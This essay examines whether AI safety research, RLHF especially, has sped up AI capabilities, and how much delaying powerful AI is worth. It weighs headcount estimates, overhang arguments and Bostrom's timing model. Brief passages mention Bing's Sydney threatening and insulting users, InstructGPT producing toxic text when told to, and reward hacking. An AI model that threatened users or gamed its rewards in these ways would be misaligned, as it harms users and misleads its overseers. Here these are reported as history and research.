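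The commenter then corrected the estimate because, with C at 10, the formula counts safety research as only a tenth of all useful preparation but treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. More computing power, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also bring it closer, and the commenter put capabilities research at less than 30% of the total. Multiplying the first estimate by 0.3 gives 0.3–3%, and the commenter's own figure was about 1%.

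Most of the disagreement is about B. The commenter thought many people in the safety community would put it near 100%, and near 1,000% for good alignment work. The table shows harm as a share of benefit for these values of B, with C at 10 and the 30% correction included.

| B | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 100% | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000% | 30% | 300% |

The commenter would think externalities worth considering if B were 100%, and would give them major weight in choosing projects if it were 1,000%. A value above 100% means that researchers advance capabilities more by accident than they would on purpose. This is hard to believe of most researchers, but a few unusual insights could raise the average a great deal.

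B and C are guesses made by people with a stake in the answer. Conjecture argued that capabilities work brings so much money and prestige that people will find plausible excuses to do it, and wanted overwhelming evidence before anyone advanced capabilities for the sake of safety. Another commenter, who had worked on two alignment teams, replied that social pressure there pushed people towards safety and away from capabilities. Either bias could distort an estimate of B.

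The formula also treats all months of safety research as interchangeable. If Soares is right that some strands of alignment research need decades of consecutive work, a lost month could matter far more than ten ordinary months. The commenter disagreed with Soares and thought he had given no real evidence for this claim.

### What do the headcounts imply?

Suppose that 20,000 equally productive people work on capabilities, and that a safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as one of them. In a year, the safety researcher adds 0.1/20,000 of the field's annual progress. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the researcher moves the field forward by about 2.6 minutes.

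*Safety Research & Resources*, a web page that summarises other people's counts, gives about 600 full-time technical safety researchers at 68 organisations in 2025, with the number growing by 21% a year. At 2.6 minutes each, together they advance capabilities by about 1.1 days a year. If that growth continued, about 730 researchers would advance capabilities by about 1.3 days in 2026.

This count covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The same page mentions an estimate by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including those at large AI companies and universities. If 3,000 of them do technical research, they advance capabilities by about 5.5 days a year.

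The 20,000 is an assumption, and the right number depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. It might be 2,000 if only the people who improve the largest models matter, or 200,000 if everyone who develops ML methods does. The effect varies in proportion:

| Capabilities researchers | One safety researcher | 600 safety researchers | 3,000 safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26 minutes | 11 days | 55 days |
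| 20,000 | 2.6 minutes | 1.1 days | 5.5 days |
| 200,000 | 16 seconds | 2.6 hours | 13 hours |

All these figures assume that work on capabilities is perfectly parallel, so the true effect of ordinary work is probably smaller.

One researcher's contribution to safety is also small. Each of 600 equally productive safety researchers moves the safety field forward by 1/600 of a year, or about 14.6 hours. If C is 10, the 2.6 minutes cancel out 26 minutes of safety progress, or 3% of the researcher's contribution. Correcting for other causes of AI progress reduces this to 0.9%, close to the commenter's figure.

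Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own small acceleration, these would quickly add up. This is a good reason not to round 2.6 minutes down to zero. But the safety benefits add up too, so the harm is 3% of the benefit whether we count one researcher or all 600. The three-factor estimate already includes everyone, because A is the size of the whole safety field.

### How much do rare ideas matter?

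An average can be misleading if a few contributions account for most of the speedup. Suppose a safety researcher publishes an idea that saves the capabilities field a month. The ordinary side effects of all 600 researchers, at a combined 1.1 days a year, would take about 28 years to save as much time, and those of one average researcher would take nearly 17,000 years.

So rare ideas can make up most of the total even if almost nobody has one. If the safety field produced such an idea once every 28 years, the field's average effect on capabilities would double. If it produced one every five years, the total would be about 7 days a year instead of 1.1, and B would be about 66% instead of 10%. With 600 safety researchers, C at 10 and the 30% correction, the harm would then be about 6% of the benefit. Someone who looked only at typical safety papers could easily miss these rare ideas and put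 B at 10%.

Safety benefits are probably concentrated in a few ideas as well, so this concentration doesn't show that safety research does more harm than good. It does suggest that researchers should be most careful when something works surprisingly well. If a robustness project happens to reveal a way to halve the cost of training, the researcher can publish the robustness results and leave out the training method. This sacrifices much less than avoiding robustness research altogether, but it works only if the researcher recognises the discovery, and Soares's comparison with probability theory was about insights whose use nobody could foresee.

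In the discussion under its post, Conjecture went further and said that a few results can change the field's direction as well as its speed. Conjecture believes the field took up today's approach of building ever larger general language models when OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to the benefits of scale. The field might otherwise have built systems out of smaller, specialised models, which Conjecture considers safer. If this is right, measuring the speedup in minutes leaves out some of the most important effects. But the argument mainly applies to a handful of very prominent results, and gives little reason to raise the estimate for an ordinary safety paper.

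### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture also argued that progress grows exponentially, so a small early gain can have large consequences later. It drew two curves of AI capability over time, one slightly higher at the start, and the higher one reached a lethal level much sooner. A commenter pointed out that the "small" gain in the drawing equalled the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. To make a gain that large, someone might have to get GPT-3's performance with the computing power used for the much smaller GPT-2.

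Exponential growth doesn't make a head start longer. Suppose capability starts at level 1, doubles every year and becomes dangerous at level 1,024, which takes ten years. If a discovery raises the level by 10% at the start, the dangerous level arrives earlier by

log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days

A discovery that raises the level by 10% in year 8 also brings the dangerous level forward by 50 days. The early discovery's lead grows from 0.1 levels to about 51 by year 9, but by then the field advances that far in 50 days. Similarly, shifting the curve a year earlier brings every later milestone forward by a year.

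If the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, a discovery that would have taken the rest of the field 50 days brings later progress forward by 50 days and doesn't otherwise change it. This is true even if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that it keeps accelerating and would reach infinity at a finite date. One commenter thought that compounding might still work in that case.

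Conjecture replied with an example. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if the field already had $20 billion growing at the same rate, the discovery puts total investment about six months ahead of schedule, and that lead is the same ten years later.

Compounding does make an early discovery worse than a late one if the discovery changes the growth rate. Conjecture suggested that better results could do this by making AI look more impressive, which attracts investment and speeds up later research. Suppose a striking demonstration permanently shortens the doubling time from 12 months to 11.5. With ten doublings to go, the dangerous level arrives five months sooner, but with two to go, it arrives one month sooner. Few safety papers are likely to affect investment in the whole field, but a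 popular product based on one might.

Early speedups may also shrink over time. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the commenter who appears to be Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Building computing capacity, training people and developing products all take time, and better AI speeds them up by less than a year.

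There is a little evidence against this shrinking. Another commenter described unpublished work at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, on past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances didn't seem to change the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which would mean that the head start they gave lasted. The commenter called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and nothing close to rigorous statistics, so it only weakly supports counting the full year.

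### Would someone else have done it?

A contribution is replaceable if somebody else would soon make it anyway, so its only effect is to produce the result sooner. If progress also depends on other things, such as computing power, getting the result six months early brings powerful AI forward by less than six months.

Conjecture thought that people rely on this argument too readily. Markets become efficient when many well-informed people compete to exploit every opportunity. In early 2023, few ML researchers worked at the cutting edge, and they had faced little commercial pressure until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An idea that seems obvious to one researcher may therefore go unused for years.

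Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run by a language model, knew about this technique for a few years before it spread. Companies then trained models to use it. Conjecture concluded that the delay had drastically slowed progress.

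One participant in the discussion replied that the technique spread instead because models became smart enough to benefit from it. Researchers at AI companies had often discussed the idea, and it is an obvious thing to try on mathematics problems. If that explanation is right, earlier publicity would have changed little. Neither side showed how much the technique would have improved earlier models, which is the evidence needed to settle the question. Conjecture's general argument has weakened since 2023 by its own logic, because more people, with more money behind them, now compete for the same improvements.

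Replaceability reduces the safety benefit as well as the harm. If another group would have published the same method two months later, the safety researcher has brought both the capability gain and the safety gain forward by two months, so the ratio of harm to benefit stays the same.

The ratio changes if other people would have found only half of the result. Suppose a training method makes a model more accurate and also makes its internal workings easier to inspect. Competitors would have discovered the gain in accuracy two months later because accuracy sells, but nobody would have worked on inspection for another two years. Publishing the method brings the capability gain forward by two months and the safety gain by two years. The opposite can happen with a feature that customers want, such as a chatbot that insults people less often. If companies were about to build it anyway but the safety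 team's version includes a general method that nobody else was close to finding, most of what the team adds is capability. (Much of the dispute over RLHF is about which of these cases it was.)

Even a strong replaceability argument isn't a reason to do pure capabilities work because, as one commenter noted, it implies only that the harm is small. Conjecture said its main concern was people who advance capabilities deliberately and justify this as helping alignment, and a reply to its post agreed that they matter much more than the side effects of safety research. B is about 100% for such people by definition, so with 20,000 capabilities researchers, each such person advances the field by 26 minutes a year instead of 2.6.

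### What does it cost to avoid a topic?

If two topics were otherwise equally good, the commenter who made the three-factor estimate would still choose the one with the smaller externality. But the same commenter guesses that avoiding 30% of safety topics altogether would lose at least two to four times as much value as scaling all safety work down by an equal amount. The first people to work on a topic usually find the easiest valuable results, and later arrivals partly duplicate one another's work. Scaling everything down removes the least productive work on each topic but keeps the most productive work, which would be lost if researchers avoided the topic altogether.

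How much one researcher can speed up the field depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose there are ten equally important topics with 100 researchers each, and progress on a topic is the square root of the number of people working on it. Each topic yields 10 units of progress, for a total of 100.

| Policy | Researchers on each open topic | Total progress | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 on ten topics | 100 | 0 |
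| Cut every topic by 30% | 70 on ten topics | 84 | 16 |
| Close three topics and lose their researchers | 100 on seven topics | 70 | 30 |
| Close three topics and move their researchers | 143 on seven topics | 84 | 16 |

Closing three topics and losing their researchers causes nearly twice the loss of an even cut, which is close to the low end of the commenter's range. If the researchers move to the seven remaining topics, the loss falls to 16 units, the same as from an even cut of 300 of the field's 1,000 researchers. A factor of four would require returns to diminish much faster, or the avoided topics to be better than average. The avoided topics may well be better, because some problems that make today's models less useful, such as unreliability or confident false statements, are also safety problems.

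Suppose the three closed topics caused all of the safety field's capability externalities. If those externalities reduce the value of safety research by 1%, closing the topics saves 1 unit and loses 16. With 600 safety researchers, 20,000 capabilities researchers, C = 10 and the 30% correction, B would have to exceed about 180% before closing the topics did more good than harm. If safety researchers were 10% as numerous as capabilities researchers, B would have to exceed about 54%.

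Less progress is lost if researchers are badly distributed to begin with. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that many important safety problems without large externalities were neglected. Suppose that 750 of the 1,000 researchers work on the three topics with externalities, and the other 250 are spread evenly over the remaining seven. Total progress is then about 89 units, and moving everyone to the seven neglected topics reduces it to 84, a loss of 6%. With 600 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, closing the three topics in this case is worthwhile if B exceeds about 70%.

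Researchers can often avoid most of the harm without giving up a topic, for example by testing a new detector on an existing model or leaving a faster training method unpublished. Students have even less reason to avoid whole topics, because trying to improve models is one of the best ways to learn how they work, and a beginner's attempts are unlikely to advance the field.

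## Has safety research sped up AI in known cases?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) probably sped up AI. People who have debated its effect estimate the speedup at anywhere from a few days to about two months. The other cases people cite are weaker, because the safety research had little clear effect on later products or because people outside the safety field could easily have had the same idea.

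### Why did safety researchers develop RLHF?

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and explains why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their expected consequences and train it to take the actions they judged best. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

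Before 2017, though, most ML researchers Christiano talked to thought the approach was impractical because human judgements are expensive to collect, so they took no interest in the deeper problems. Christiano wanted a working basic version so that people could see where it failed and start on the fixes. Several of the fixes he had in mind, including debate between AI systems, also require learning from expensive human judgements.

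The first project taught simple simulated robots and Atari players. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who also wanted to work toward debate, started a larger team at OpenAI to apply RLHF to language models. The team finished its first project in 2019. It had to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models, in parallel with OpenAI's work on GPT-2. A follow-up paper refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products.

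### What did RLHF add to GPT-3?

The product was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made it. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score r and predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

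1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Finally, the researchers trained the imitation model by trial and error to produce high-scoring answers. They penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise produce bad answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the full-sized GPT-3. The final stage of InstructGPT's training took about 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3.

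InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. In tasks meant to use only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When Ouyang and colleagues told both models to write something toxic, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers had told the contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training.

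Whether this counts as a gain in general capabilities depends on how they are measured. On several standard language tests, InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Judged by these tests alone, RLHF would seem to have no capability externality. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire includes helpfulness and following clear instructions among general capabilities, and on those RLHF was a large advance.

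According to Christiano, RLHF doesn't appear to increase the kinds of capability directly relevant to risk. He thinks it affects timelines indirectly, by making AI systems more useful. This effect is hard to detect by testing a model, because it depends on how customers and investors respond.

### Did ChatGPT succeed because of RLHF?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Two months later, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitation learning, which trains a model only on examples of good answers, works nearly as well, and that cruder methods can fix many obvious problems. He also argued that as RLHF became more commercially valuable, it became more certain that someone else would have done it.

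The InstructGPT results support him only in part. Contractors preferred the RLHF model's answers to the imitation model's 73.4% of the time, a clear advantage, but that percentage doesn't show how much better the answers were or whether customers would have paid for the difference.

Christiano's main critic in the comments, whom he calls Oliver, was baffled by the claim. Oliver said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it solved the problem that had made earlier chatbots fail, which was that they said things that embarrassed their makers. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation with ordinary users, was easy to try, and appeared when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

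The effect of full RLHF can be roughly judged by comparing two OpenAI models from 2022: text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. One regular user noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 than from 002 to 003, while another commenter found ChatGPT far better at dialogue than 002. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between 002 and 003, so RLHF may not account for all of the difference between them. Comparing the two also understates the contribution of human feedback, because 002 had already learned from people's ratings.

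In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, soon began threatening and insulting users. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and Oliver concluded from this that the best alternative to RLHF produced a commercially unviable product. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. It repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not.

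One commenter guesses that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only modestly but prevent many bad ones, which worry a company most when it is deciding whether to release a chatbot. That would reconcile much of this evidence, and would make average answer quality a poor measure of how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

### Would other people have developed it anyway?

Ouyang and colleagues list earlier research, much of it from other groups, that used human feedback to train systems for dialogue, translation and story writing. Other groups were teaching language models to follow instructions by training them on large collections of ordinary language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained two models this way, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to them nearly 80% of the time. So the components of RLHF were widely available, but the nearest published alternative was clearly worse.

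Oliver pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF before ChatGPT except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done the same or something equally good without the earlier safety research. Oliver replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Oliver would have found examples from companies with no connection to Christiano more convincing.

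According to Christiano, the gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do would have closed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so the surge of attention came at most about 15 weeks early. Powerful AI would be sped up by less than that, because attention is only one driver of progress. This estimate assumes that GPT-4 would have impressed the public as much without RLHF and a chat interface, which Oliver would presumably deny.

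### How much sooner will powerful AI arrive?

Oliver estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Oliver was counting $200–500 billion of total AI investment in 2023, including much of the spending of companies like Google and Microsoft. The extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that total, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

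Another commenter thought the total was much too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when their whole workforces were 100,000–200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion combined. Oliver's $10 billion would be 20% of that, which makes his figure either more alarming or less believable.

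Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. To illustrate how such an estimate could work, using invented numbers, suppose investment grows by 50% a year and accounts for a third of AI progress. An extra 2–5% would then put investment about two and a half to six weeks ahead of schedule, and powerful AI would arrive roughly one to two weeks sooner.

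He estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Oliver estimated 8–16 weeks. Oliver thought the extra money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as harmful. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his figures RLHF alone would have brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

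In a footnote added much later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about 4.4 days. He thought he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten.

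Even this modest guess of about 1.1 days a year equals the contribution of 600 average safety researchers, if each advances capabilities by 2.6 minutes a year. The guess also covers more than RLHF. Christiano thinks the stronger case against safety researchers is that they helped to train large language models.

### Was it worth it?

If the safety field makes 600 researcher-years of progress a year, it loses less than 7 researcher-years in four days and 46–92 in four to eight weeks. If safety research is only a tenth of all preparation for powerful AI, the total loss over four to eight weeks is 460–920 researcher-years. Someone who accepts Oliver's estimate therefore needs to believe that developing RLHF early had very large safety benefits.

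One commenter argued that Christiano's safety work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. But he conceded that the benefits of being early were smaller than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he had expected. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

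Chat models gave safety researchers something new to study. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 analysis of 521 safety papers and posts, used an AI model to classify how far each result depended on advanced AI. The share of work that stronger models had materially helped nearly tripled from 2019–2022 to 2023, and the analysis suggests the arrival of capable chat models as a possible reason. Any good chat model would have brought this benefit, whoever built it.

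I am not confident in either side's number, but Oliver seems right that RLHF mattered commercially, and Christiano seems right that others would have developed it before long.

 

### Interpretability and new model designs

Interpretability research has influenced the design of at least one new kind of model. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. They wanted to understand how models learn from the text they are given, as a step towards checking what models are doing.

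Later that year a group centred at Stanford published *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper on state space models, an alternative to transformers that can process long texts with less computation. These models were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, the group tested them on small artificial tasks, one of them modelled on what induction heads do, and found that they struggled to recall earlier words and compare them with later ones. The group then designed a new component to do both, which closed most of the gap.

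The influence is well documented, because the paper cites the research on induction heads as a source for one of its main tests. The effect on timelines was probably small. The other main test, in which a model must recall which item was paired with which, came from older ML research and exposed a similar weakness, so the researchers might have found the problem without Anthropic's work. The best-known chatbots of the next few years were also still largely transformers.

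### Step-by-step reasoning

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. One model was trained only on whether the final answer was right, and the other on people's judgements of each step, a method called process supervision. When used to choose the best of many attempted solutions, the model trained on steps picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the other. OpenAI also presented process supervision as a safety advance, because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse rather than for reaching the right answer by any route.

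Process supervision looks like a forerunner of the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained them for outsiders to tell how much process supervision contributed. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported building a comparable model, R1, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps and found that the benefits didn't justify the extra computation. So process supervision may have helped OpenAI, but it wasn't necessary for building a reasoning model.

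Conjecture thought progress had slowed because chain-of-thought prompting took years to spread beyond users of AI Dungeon. Its opponent, apparently Christiano, thought the delay had almost no effect. He pointed out that the technique became popular around the time of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, and played no part in products like ChatGPT.

The point about products looks wrong in hindsight, since reasoning models are trained to do much the same thing. Conjecture was right that the technique would matter, but it is unclear whether publicizing it earlier would have led to reasoning models sooner. The case also provides little evidence about capability externalities, since most of the people who found the technique early were playing a game rather than doing safety research.

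### Research with no obvious side effect

Researchers have worked on adversarial robustness for more than a decade, and no well-known advance in general capabilities has come from it. But *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still lists it among the challenges that the field has not fully solved, and a method that works might advance general capabilities more than earlier attempts did. Christiano expects better robustness to make AI systems more useful in practice, and so to attract the same objections as RLHF.

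Theoretical work provides clearer examples. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* gives the example of a 2022 paper that defines reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The paper consists of definitions, proofs and small worked examples, and offers no method for training a stronger model. The definitions may eventually help someone design better rewards, but any immediate effect would have shown up within three years.

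### What can a few histories establish?

The famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember RLHF for the ChatGPT release that followed it and rarely write about safety papers that led to nothing. These cases also don't represent the current field well. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), papers on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling made up 60% of safety papers in 2025, up from 18% in 2020. Most of this work tries to attack or constrain models, so the histories of RLHF and induction heads are weak evidence about its effects on capabilities.

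A better estimate would start from a list of safety papers chosen without regard to their consequences. The 2026 analysis has such a list, but it measures how much safety research depends on capabilities, not the reverse. Of the 477 contributions it could classify, only 13 needed the most advanced models for their central result. Researchers could use the same list to check which capabilities papers cite each contribution, and whether they use its methods or only mention it in passing.

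Even a random sample could easily miss rare cases. If one safety contribution in 500 speeds up AI as much as RLHF did, a sample of 100 would include no such contributions about 82% of the time. Sampling is better for learning about ordinary papers, but histories are more informative about the rare ones that may account for most of the harm. The history of RLHF shows that a safety project can have a large commercial effect that standard capability tests miss. We can't learn from it how often this happens, and estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI still depend on guesses about what OpenAI's competitors would have done.

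## Does a later arrival of powerful AI make it safer?

A later arrival probably makes powerful AI safer, though waiting also has downsides. Holding back progress for a year now may add less than a year of useful preparation, because the field may later make up some of the lost progress, and a year of safety research just before powerful AI arrives may achieve more than a year of it now.

The case for delay is that it gives researchers time to do more safety work, governments time to pass laws and set up bodies to enforce them, and everyone longer to notice what goes wrong with existing systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), adds that the public needs time to discuss how society should use AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants developers to spend extra time on careful operations,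 alignment, interpretability and testing. Delay could also help less directly. One commenter on Soares's note about serial time mentioned programmes that recruit students into the field, which take years to produce results.

### How much of the delay survives?

Holding back an improvement can create an overhang of unused capability, because the supply of chips, money and trained people may keep growing in the meantime. Whoever makes the improvement later can then apply it on a larger scale, so AI advances faster for a while.

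The commenter who made the three-factor estimate in 2023 thought this effect cancelled much of the harm of faster progress. He is almost certainly Christiano, because he responds in the first person to Conjecture's criticism of Christiano's overhang argument. He guessed that a year's advance now brings powerful AI forward by only half a year, so people would lose a year now and get half a year back later. If later years are worth twice as much as current ones, the gain equals the loss.

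For example, suppose AI will reach some intermediate level in two years and become dangerous six years after that. A discovery brings the intermediate level forward by a year, but the dangerous level then takes another six and a half years. If each year before the intermediate level counts as one unit of preparation and each year after it counts as two, people get 2 + 12 = 14 units without the discovery and 1 + 13 = 14 units with it, even though the discovery makes dangerous AI arrive six months sooner.

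More generally, let f be the fraction of a lost year that people get back later, and v the value of a later year compared with a year now. Then

Cost of losing a year now = 1 − f × v

| Fraction regained (f) | Later years worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth ten times as much (v = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −4 |

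A negative cost means that faster progress now is good for safety. Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he put the average advantage of later work at less than tenfold. If later work were worth ten times as much (v = 10), acceleration would help as long as more than a tenth of the lost time was regained. But f, the fraction regained, is also a guess. The little evidence about it comes from AI Impacts' unpublished work on past technologies, which suggests that head starts tend to last. That would put f near zero.

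The fraction also depends on what people hold back. Christiano thought that failing to think of RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting was a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because both are fairly obvious and quick to adopt. A chip factory takes years to build, so a delay caused by not having one should last longer.

Postponing a large training run may barely delay dangerous AI capabilities if other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a six-week postponement would delay them by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. He expects a much longer delay from a rule that developers wait 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research. Full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and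 automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

### When is it dangerous to close an overhang?

Conjecture objected that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. It also pointed out that nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which models. A technique that is harmless in one model may be dangerous in the next, and if people already know it, developers will build it into the next model from the start.

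Another commenter described an extreme case of overhang, in which the hardware and models are already good enough for dangerous AI and only one trick is missing. Publishing the trick would then bring dangerous AI at once, leaving no later period in which people could make up the lost time.

The same commenter described a case in which closing an overhang would be clearly good. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away, and pressing a button would produce ten years of capabilities progress immediately, followed by ten years with none. Progress would then resume as if nobody had pressed the button. Dangerous AI would still arrive in year 20, but researchers would have an extra decade to study the more advanced models.

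Real discoveries fall between these cases. The commenter thought closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early has no lasting effect on later progress. An impressive product fails the second condition if it attracts investment or gives engineers longer to learn from it. When another participant objected that this amounted to rejecting anything with a downside, the commenter retreated to the weaker claim that the harm from lost time usually outweighs the benefit, though neither of them estimated how often.

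### When does safety research achieve most?

Christiano thought faster AI progress was good for safety until about GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, and bad afterwards. He guessed that if GPT-3 had existed in 2010, AI would have reached its early-2023 level around 2018, so the ten-year head start would have shrunk to five. Progress would also have been slower from then on, because researchers would already have found the easy improvements and been paying for larger training runs. Society would have had longer to respond to the risk, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

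By 2023 he thought that faster progress was probably harmful, but less harmful than people who ignore overhangs would guess. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind and conclude that good safety work had only started once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

Amodei's position in September 2026 is close to that later verdict. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. His judgment about 2023 is less convincing because his company was building models then.

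Some safety research needs capable models. One commenter on Soares's note gave an example from interpretability. People can't make much sense of the visual patterns that a small network learns from handwritten digits, but they can understand most of those that a deeper network learns from a large collection of photographs. But very few of the contributions in the 2026 analysis of safety research needed the most advanced models. Older models were enough for most of the work people have chosen to do, though they may not be enough for the most important work.

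The answer is different for theory that takes a long time to develop. If Soares is right that some research needs 25 consecutive years, a year now is worth as much to that research as a year later, so v is 1. Regaining half of a lost year would still leave the research six months short. Someone who expects safety to come from theory should therefore worry more about early acceleration than someone who expects it to come from experiments on nearly dangerous models.

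Another commenter on the note wanted to lengthen the period between when people understand the basic shape of the systems that will become general AI and when strong superintelligence arrives. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period, say from five years to ten, might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Keeping the systems in use close to the best that technology allows could help, because people would see sooner what they were dealing with. A critic asked why such work would bring the start of the period forward any more than the end. Another critic expected people to build superintelligence before they understood its basic shape, which would leave no such period to lengthen.

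### What does a year of waiting cost?

Bostrom, whose 2002 principle began this debate, calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) how much people already alive would lose if superintelligence were delayed. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

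In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also models waiting for safer AI. The risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and meanwhile people die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40. After a successful launch, the rate drops to m₁ = 1/1,400. It follows from his equations that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

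(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 19%. The acceptable risk at launch is lower when safety progress is faster, because each extra year of waiting reduces the risk more. The table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the acceptable risk added.

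| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

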